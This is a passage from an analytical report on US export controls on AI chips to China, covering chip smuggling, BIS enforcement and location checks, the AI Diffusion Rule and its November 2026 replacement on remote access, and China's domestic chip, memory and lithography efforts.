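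Controls can therefore succeed even when they leak. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that no export control is leakproof and that the aim should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale." On Epoch AI's central estimate, China would have had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 without smuggling, and the United States would have had 12 times China's compute instead of 8 times. By the same formula as before, smuggling shortened the American lead by about two to three and a half months. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents, the loss would be about four to seven months.

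The world's compute has recently been tripling every year, so smugglers would also have to expand very quickly to keep their share of it. Even if enforcement only kept smuggling from growing, smuggled chips would matter less each year.

Smuggling is more dangerous to a strategy of confinement, because that strategy can fail if just one Chinese project has enough compute. At the end of 2025, 660,000 H100 equivalents would have been slightly more than SpaceXAI was using. The smuggled chips belong to many different buyers, but in an emergency the Chinese government could try to pool them.

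### Enforcement and location checks

BIS has few resources for policing this trade. In January 2026, Congress was preparing to give it $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The alleged Super Micro scheme alone involved more than ten times that amount. A 25 percent share of the $2.4 billion in licensed sales would be $600 million, enough to run the agency for two and a half years at that budget.

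Enforcement depends on political will as well as money. BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told The Cipher Brief that the United States could reduce chip smuggling "to negligible levels if it wanted to." He thinks technology for verifying chips' locations would be enough.

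The simplest technical check on a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because a busy network can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be.

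Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, uses software that customers install on their servers. The software sends Nvidia data about the chips and, on the two newest generations, can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can use the system to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where those chips are.

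Nvidia offered this system as an option but opposed a law that would require location checks. Its trade association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, recalls Nvidia representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

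Nvidia changed course on November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's House hearing. It said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, and would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It has also become more open to legal limits on exports, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

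The new requirement covers only part of the problem. Fleet Intelligence monitors a little more than 100,000 chips so far, probably around 1 percent of Nvidia's annual production, and the company has not announced penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A smuggler can leave the software off. An inspector who knew that the chips should be reporting might notice that they weren't, but by then they could already be in China. A company in Beijing can also rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet while the chip passes every location check.

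## Third countries: the AI Diffusion Rule, rented computing and the 2026 replacement

Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips without a US license and then rent them to a company in Beijing. The United States required licenses for shipments to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and for sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Malaysia was not one of the 40, and the buyer was not Chinese. The customer in Beijing used the chips over the internet without receiving any of them. It sent data and got back results, which could include the weights of a trained model.

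BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." That is a natural reading of a law about exports, but it lets a Chinese laboratory use chips that it is not allowed to own.

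In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited which countries could receive large numbers of chips. The Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply, and in November 2026 issued a rule that limits who may use chips abroad.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups.

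- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany. Companies headquartered in these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a license, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau. BIS kept its existing presumption that it would refuse.
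- Everyone else, or about 150 countries. This middle group included India, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

Most of the rule's detail concerns the middle group. BIS stated its limits in total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of computing power, but seems to have derived them from round numbers of H100s. Dividing the limits by an H100's TPP, about 15,800, gives almost exactly the following figures.

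| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, whole country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved company, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved company, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
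| Each approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would have presumed approval for ordinary licenses until a country reached its cap, and refused them after that. It planned to count only licensed chips toward the cap, which made the cap less strict than it looks. Small orders needed no license, so 30 separate buyers taking 1,700 chips each could have brought in more in one year than the country's three-year allowance. BIS did require each buyer to certify that it was within its own limit.

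Approved companies also had their own limits, separate from the country cap. To be approved, a data center operator had to accept security conditions and go through a review by several government departments. Any company headquartered outside the embargoed countries and Macau could apply.

Cloud companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a broader approval to build data centers almost anywhere without applying separately for each country. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

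### The control on model weights

The rule also required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have denied these licenses by default for destinations outside the close partners, because it worried that a single stolen or diverted copy could spread without limit.

This control on model weights was the rule's main answer to rented computing. It covered weights produced in other countries if the training used chips under American jurisdiction. A Chinese laboratory could still have rented chips in Malaysia to train a large model, but it would have needed a license to take the weights home. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, warns cloud providers that BIS might treat them as having aided a violation if they helped such a customer train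 a controlled model and the customer then exported it without a license. Companies that bought chips in the partner countries without needing a license had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model of this size.

A country that pooled its full allowance of 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed would need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A small buyer with 1,700 chips would need nearly five years.

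BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. These exemptions left a large gap, because several leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights and could have trained on rented chips and published the result without a license. Each improvement in the best open model would also have raised the capability threshold above which closed models were controlled.

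### A lead of twelve months

BIS wrote that its limits for approved companies were "approximately 12 months, or one generation," behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. It wanted the delay partly for safety, so that the government and developers could understand each generation's risks and find ways to reduce them before the weights and the largest clusters spread worldwide. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead for a similar reason, and because of this delay the Diffusion Rule came closer to confinement than the American chip rules before or after it.

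The lag would probably have grown. The limit per company rose eightfold between the start of 2025 and the start of 2027. If training clusters had grown as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year, they would have become 20 times larger over the same period, and the lag would have grown from 12 months to about 19. This estimate is somewhat too high, because developers also get more compute by training for longer on the same chips.

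The limits on location would not have forced companies to move much compute. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under the rule, they would have had to keep at least three-quarters of it, or 53 percent of the world's total, in the United States and partner countries. About 75 percent of the world's compute was already in the United States alone. The limits would have mattered later if power shortages at home had pushed American companies to build more of their data centers in places like the Gulf.

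They also allowed far more compute into the middle group than the 50,000-chip figure suggests. Seven percent of the five companies' compute comes to about a million H100 equivalents. If all five had chosen Malaysia, they could have placed that much there, 20 times the ordinary country cap and more than half of China's stock. The Diffusion Rule would mainly have determined who owned and guarded the data centers in such countries, and would have done less to limit their total size. It would also have let Chinese customers keep renting chips for inference, smaller training runs and open models.

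### The case against the rule

American companies and foreign governments both protested the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

The division was awkward even for close allies, because it split the European Union and left out NATO members such as Poland. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* remarked on the "one across-the-board allocation for every country," which gave India the same allowance as a country with a thousandth of its population. A government that wanted much more had to rely on American cloud companies or persuade BIS to approve its own companies. It also could not plan far ahead, because BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. The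 United Arab Emirates' May 2025 agreement provided for 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the ordinary cap would have allowed the country over three years.

Resentment of this kind would have harmed the United States, but not where the chip strategy is most vulnerable, because the countries whose factories and tools make denial possible (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) were all in the close group. The United States risked losing customers, sites for data centers and help with enforcement. Help with enforcement matters a good deal because smugglers work through countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where BIS cannot inspect much without the local government's cooperation.

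The other main objection was that countries at their limit would turn to Huawei. As with sales to China, Huawei's shortage of chips weakens this argument in the short run. To replace 50,000 H100s, a country would have needed about 83,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, if each performs 60 percent as well as an H100. That is roughly a tenth of what Huawei made in 2025. A handful of countries might have obtained that many if Beijing had made it a priority, but each shipment would have left less compute in China, an acceptable result for anyone mainly concerned about a takeoff before 2030. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because the caps would have given countries a reason to start building around Huawei's products early.

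### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to begin complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported that BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and promised to formally rescind and replace the rule. It did neither until November 2026. In the meantime the rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, especially where it had restated older guidance.

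Chinese companies continued to rent computing capacity abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that this let them use restricted chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Singapore has little land or spare power, so developers have built much of the region's new capacity across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest large models in Southeast Asian data centers, mostly under leases from non-Chinese owners. This makes it more likely that the Blackwell chips apparently used for some leading Chinese models were rented rather than smuggled.

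The amount of compute involved is hard to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment puts cloud investment in three Southeast Asian countries at $21 billion, which would buy about 780,000 H200s at the Chinese price. That is a rough upper limit. The true number must be much lower, because the money also has to pay for land, buildings and power equipment, and some of the capacity will go to other customers. But the $21 billion leaves out smaller operators and every other country.

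If Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 500,000 H100s abroad, on top of the 1.9 million that China had at home at the end of 2025, they would shorten the American lead by one to two months, which is less than smuggling probably has. This estimate uses the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into a lag, and its range reflects how fast China's compute might grow afterward.

The effect on a single company could be much larger. A developer unable to assemble a big cluster of matching Nvidia chips in China could lease one in Johor, with the manufacturer's support, and avoid most of the practical difficulties of smuggled hardware.

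### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule came out on November 15, 2026, and took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. (The administration uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI in general.) BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Such a statement is unusual for an agency, and it is consistent with reports that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

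The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 H100s. Fewer than 380 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would reach the same threshold, which is less than half of the small-order allowance in the Diffusion Rule. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

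An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its chips among several buildings. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as though they were one site. It also counts all the Chinese customers at a site together. Unlinked sites each get their own allowance, but a Chinese company would need more than 130 of them to rent the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and it could not connect them for one large training run. It could still use them for inference or to run many AI systems that work independently.

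Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also treats access given to a non-Chinese company as restricted if that company trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Exporters must find out how a data center checks its customers and whether any of those customers are ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. Nvidia and the server makers therefore have a strong reason to ask questions, although a well-built shell company may still pass their checks.

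The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center in Thailand begins with local customers and later signs a large Chinese one, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within Thailand, which needs a license even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the chips at that point must get the license, including an operator that took no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that American-owned data centers abroad are not exempt.

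Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions." BIS will accept public comments until January 19, leaving it only four weeks to make any changes before the license deadline.

Section 744.24 has one exception. A data center needs no license for computing power that Chinese companies use only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social network or the next product in an online store, provided that someone files a report with BIS. The definition excludes any system that generates new content. The exception probably spares companies like ByteDance and Alibaba a good deal of disruption to their foreign businesses. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and BIS would be relying on the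 report, and on the data center's honesty or BIS inspectors, to know that nobody had switched the chips to that use.

### Licenses for five countries

The new rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the government can add more countries to the list. When reviewing applications, officials will consider how well each country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). That gives the five governments a reason to cooperate. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

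Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need this license if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports that identify the parties, the chips and their total computing power. Microsoft can still equip a data center in Johor without applying, while a Malaysian company there has to apply and wait for a decision. The Diffusion Rule also favored American cloud companies, but it limited how much they could build, which the new rule does not.

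Under separate rules for the United Arab Emirates, most shipments need a license, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, but companies on an approved list don't need one.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule at the same time, ending the three groups of countries, the caps, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the special approvals for data centers. BIS kept an exception that lets manufacturers ship chips for development, production and storage without a license. More importantly, it kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan remains under American jurisdiction even when a company mounts it in a foreign-made server and installs it in Malaysia. Section 744.24 depends on the worldwide rule because most of the chips it is meant to cover never pass through the United States.

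The new rule is much stricter than the Diffusion Rule about Chinese customers and much looser about everyone else. Saudi Arabia or India can build a cluster as large as any in America, subject to whatever licenses already applied. This arguably suits the chip strategy better, since China is the rival the bloc wants to keep behind. Someone worried about any new project reaching the frontier, or about weights being stolen from a badly guarded data center, would have preferred the Diffusion Rule.

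How strict the new rule is will depend on licensing. BIS will review data-center applications case by case, which Legal 500 takes as a sign that the agency is open to granting them. No one outside the government yet knows what factors it will consider, or what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. The H200 approvals suggest that case-by-case review can let many chips through, since they covered about a quarter of the chips companies asked to ship to China.

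### Whether BIS has the authority

The law that empowers BIS covers exports of goods, software and technology. BIS can argue that the new rule still regulates goods, since it requires a license to move a chip or change its use. WilmerHale thinks that in substance BIS also appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to foreign customers, which the agency's earlier advice placed outside the rules.

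BIS weakened its position by lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts. WilmerHale infers that BIS supported the bill because it thought it needed the extra power, and an operator challenging the new rule would certainly make that point. The remote access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, now part of the annual defense bill, could settle some of the dispute if Congress passes them.

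The license requirement for data centers that already serve Chinese customers seems especially open to challenge. A license permits something otherwise forbidden, and WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. In many cases the chips arrived legally and their use has not changed.

Since 2023, BIS rules have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says that this requirement has always covered chips sent to a data center where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If that is right, some companies with data centers built around a single Chinese tenant have been breaking the law for years, and BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable." BIS's reading has some support,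 because the agency had already described the 2023 requirement in the Diffusion Rule as covering shipments made on behalf of Chinese companies. But that description did not mention remote users, and BIS's general advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite.

These doubts may matter less in practice than in court. A data center that loses access to the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon have trouble competing, so most operators will probably comply whether or not they think the rule is valid. The exceptions would be operators with a Chinese customer on a long lease and no plans to expand, since they could keep running their existing chips for years.

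### Renting and buying in a takeoff

The new rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. Chinese customers could rent compute in American data centers as of May 2026, and the rule does not obviously stop them. The US government could monitor and give orders to an American provider more easily than a Malaysian one, but it would still be strange to forbid these rentals in Malaysia while allowing them in the United States.

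A supporter of confinement may have reason to let the renting continue. A chip sold or smuggled into China stays there, whereas the owner of a rented chip can disconnect the customer in minutes. If Chinese laboratories came to depend on foreign data centers, Washington could cut off part of their compute at the start of a takeoff, when the loss would hurt most. Forcing them off those chips now gives them more reason to smuggle, to buy from Huawei and to press Beijing to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

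For this plan to work, American officials would need to know which customers were Chinese, have the power to order foreign operators to cut them off, and recognize the takeoff early enough to act. The November rule helps with the customer information and, if it survives a challenge, with the legal power. Recognizing a takeoff in time is the least certain part. CSIS thinks the United States might not learn of a Chinese breakthrough for a year or two, and by then a laboratory could have used its rented chips to train a system able to do AI research and copied the weights to China. A cutoff after that would leave the laboratory with the system but less computing power to run it.

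## China's own chips and chipmaking tools

The United States can try to cut off a Chinese customer's access to a data center in Malaysia, but it has no comparable power over chips that China makes for itself. It can only restrict the machines, materials and software used to make them. China already makes AI chips, but it is uncertain how many good ones it can make and how much of the work still depends on foreign suppliers. Both vary considerably across the steps of production.

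### Design

The controls have probably held back chip design the least. Huawei's Ascend processors are the leading Chinese AI chips, and Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin all sell competing ones. In September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Huawei plans to follow it with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, roughly doubling performance each time.

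The Ascend 960 should perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. That gives it a TPP of 16,000, almost exactly the same as Nvidia's H100. Huawei also says the 960 doubles the performance of its predecessor, so the Ascend 950 it sells now should have about half the H100's arithmetic performance. On paper, the 950 is therefore weaker than the older 910C, whose specifications are close to the H100's. This fits Congressman John Moolenaar's prediction that Huawei's chips would get worse once it had to make them in Chinese plants. However, the 950PR version is the only Chinese processor that supports FP8, an 8-bit format that makes inference cheaper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

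Engineers use specialized software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before a factory makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate this market. Huawei has been trying to replace their products. CSIS thinks this is harder than replacing Google's Android was, because Huawei could build its phone system on open-source code but has to write design software almost from scratch. In November 2026 Huawei said that it and a partner, Phlexing Technology, had produced key programs for checking designs. According to Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente*, these supposedly form a complete domestic set together with tools from other Chinese companies. Xataka still considers the factories the main bottleneck.

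### Small features without EUV

SMIC makes the processors with the older DUV machines. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so it blurs lines that are very close together. SMIC therefore uses multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, with each set of lines falling in the gaps left by the others. With this technique, SMIC reached 7-nanometer production in 2022, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

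Each extra pass takes machine time, so a plant with a given number of machines finishes fewer wafers. Each pass also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometers, and it can introduce new defects. If a chip has 20 layers with fine features and each pass has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining it, about 90 percent of the chips survive with one EUV pass per layer, but only 67 percent survive with four DUV passes per layer. (Real processes mix the two kinds of layer, so these numbers are only illustrative.) AI processors are among the largest chips made, and larger chips have lower yields because they have more area in which a defect can fall. With four DUV passes per layer, a chip twice the size would have a yield of 45 percent.

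An analysis published by the Asia Society, an American policy organization, cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much as TSMC's.

SMIC is trying to make up for low yields with volume. Tom's Hardware reports that the company wants to increase its capacity for 7- and 5-nanometer chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two plants of its own.

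A fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month implies that SMIC started from about 20,000. Each wafer has room for about 60 dies, or pieces of silicon, the size of an H100's. If a quarter of the dies worked and half the wafers went to AI chips rather than phones, SMIC could make about 1.8 million good dies a year, enough for 900,000 processors like the two-die 910C. Five times the capacity would give 4.5 million processors a year. At 60 percent of an H100 each, they would equal about 12 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. Both the yield and the share of wafers are guesses, but on these numbers SMIC's expansion could make a real difference by 2028 if it gets the machines it needs and Huawei can find the memory.

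### Memory and packaging

Finding the memory will be difficult. In mid-2025 Huawei was still buying or smuggling most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese companies could stockpile it until Washington restricted sales in December 2024. How much they have left is uncertain, but prices suggest that they are running short. Foreign HBM costs several times the normal price through unofficial channels, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers had recently raised their own prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive, which they would have had less reason to do if they had plenty in storage.

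CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is the country's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October it was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, T-Head and Cambricon could use it in commercial products in 2027 if their tests go well. By then the leading manufacturers will be at least a generation ahead.

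Yields are low because an HBM stack consists of 8 or 12 memory chips joined by tiny vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of working, a 12-layer stack works only 28 percent of the time. At 97 percent per layer, it works 69 percent of the time. On this simplified picture, CXMT could more than double its output by making each layer slightly more reliable, without buying new machines. Its present yields are therefore a poor guide to its output in two or three years.

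Huawei's Ascend 960 is supposed to have up to 288 gigabytes of memory, which would take eight of the largest HBM3E stacks. A million of these processors would need eight million working stacks. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to build 32 million. CXMT has some capacity it could divert from other memory, since it already earns 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue.

The next step, packaging, mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base with thousands of fine connections. A mistake here wastes parts that have already passed their tests. Huawei's shortages in 2025 were partly due to the difficulty of combining the 910C's two dies, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. According to the Asia Society analysis, China lacks the capacity to keep pace with the United States in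 packaging and HBM, as well as in lithography.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to compensate for weaker processors by connecting more of them. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Huawei's "super-nodes" use fast links to make hundreds or thousands of processors work almost as one machine. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of Huawei's 910C processors, and the newer Atlas 950 joins more than 9,000 chips.

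Customers had installed more than 1,000 super-nodes based on the 910C by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each was full, they contained nearly 400,000 chips in total. Huawei says it will soon be able to link 100,000 chips in a single cluster, and it has announced an architecture for a million. It also admits that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

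The AI Futures Project calculates that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 super-node needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's best server to deliver the same computing power and memory bandwidth. China is short of both wafers and memory, and the group expects the disadvantage to grow if Huawei has to replace its Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory with Chinese products. If SMIC gets a third as many good dies from each wafer as TSMC, Huawei would need roughly six wafers for every one that TSMC processes for Nvidia.

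Huawei also has to persuade programmers to use its chips. Almost the whole industry writes AI programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei offers an alternative called CANN. Switching to CANN can take months, and a badly adapted program leaves much of the chip idle. This may be one reason DeepSeek's researchers got only 60 percent of an H100's performance from the 910C. Chinese companies now have more reason to do this work, and Huawei's engineers reportedly helped DeepSeek adapt its V4 model before its release in April 2026.

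### Output and market share

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Later estimates were much higher.

| Source | Period | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | 2025 | 200,000 |
| IDC | First half of 2025 | more than 300,000 shipped |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| CSIS | 2024 and 2025 together | 1.9 million |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 shipped |
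| Bloomberg's sources, in 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910C |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | about 750,000 planned, 950PR only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

Figures from IDC, a market research firm, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), suggest that Huawei shipped more chips in six months than Lutnick expected it to make in a year. But many of those chips may have come from Taiwan. Until 2024 a shell company illegally obtained more than two million dies from TSMC for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million 910Cs, more processors than Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in all of 2025. So Lutnick's figure could be roughly right for what China itself could manufacture.

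The stock of Taiwanese dies may have supported Huawei's sales well into 2026. Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR, which SMIC makes, only for the second half of the year, so it probably shipped mostly older models in the first half. The 910C had sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Second-half shipments will be a much better test of Chinese manufacturing than anything so far, and Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in that period to reach Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

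Chinese companies have nonetheless taken a large part of their home market. IDC gives Nvidia 34 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28 percent. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19 percent, which brings the five leading Chinese suppliers to 47 percent. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia had about 64 percent a year earlier. (Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share fell to zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones, which might explain part of the difference.)

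Chinese chipmakers' larger share of the market did not mean much more compute overall. By the same calculation, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and all other suppliers together shipped about 640,000 more. Total shipments therefore grew by only about 5 percent, while the world's stock of compute was roughly tripling every year. Chip counts are an inexact measure of compute because the chips differ in quality, but Chinese production has so far mostly replaced Nvidia's lost shipments.

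### Models trained on Chinese chips

Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a single failure can interrupt the run. DeepSeek designed V4 with Huawei's chips in mind, and Huawei's whole range of super-nodes could run it from the first day, but that doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used to train it. According to Inc. Russia, the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, were still training on Nvidia chips in September 2026 and using domestic ones mainly to run finished models.

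More recent claims go further. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei's, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, a summary of a Straits Times report from November. Both companies have a reason to please Beijing, and neither claim rules out a mixture of chips. A company could run its early experiments on rented Nvidia hardware and only the final training run on Chinese chips. Even a model trained wholly on the 910C might depend on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

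DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT, the training version of Huawei's current chip, in Inner Mongolia. If each can do half as much arithmetic as an H100, the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. That would probably be enough to train a competitive model, but it would be less than 5 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. According to Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026), a weak source, super-nodes with the 950DT were still in testing in December, and Huawei did not expect to ship them in quantity until around the end of the year. If so, DeepSeek can't yet have used a large cluster of them.

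Outsiders may be able to check some of these claims once the models are public, because a model trained on Ascend chips might contain different numerical patterns from those that pointed to Blackwell chips. For now, it seems likely that Chinese chips can handle serious training, but there is no good public evidence that a leading Chinese model was developed from first experiment to release without using Nvidia chips.

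### China's EUV machine

ASML produces EUV light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser. The light then reflects off extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Zeiss takes months to make and align, and less than 1 percent of the light's energy reaches the wafer.

China has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by the technology reporter Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines and from used Nikon and Canon equipment, some of it bought at auctions. Huawei coordinates the project, and the Communist Party's top science commission oversees it. The machine's optics are still much less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's.

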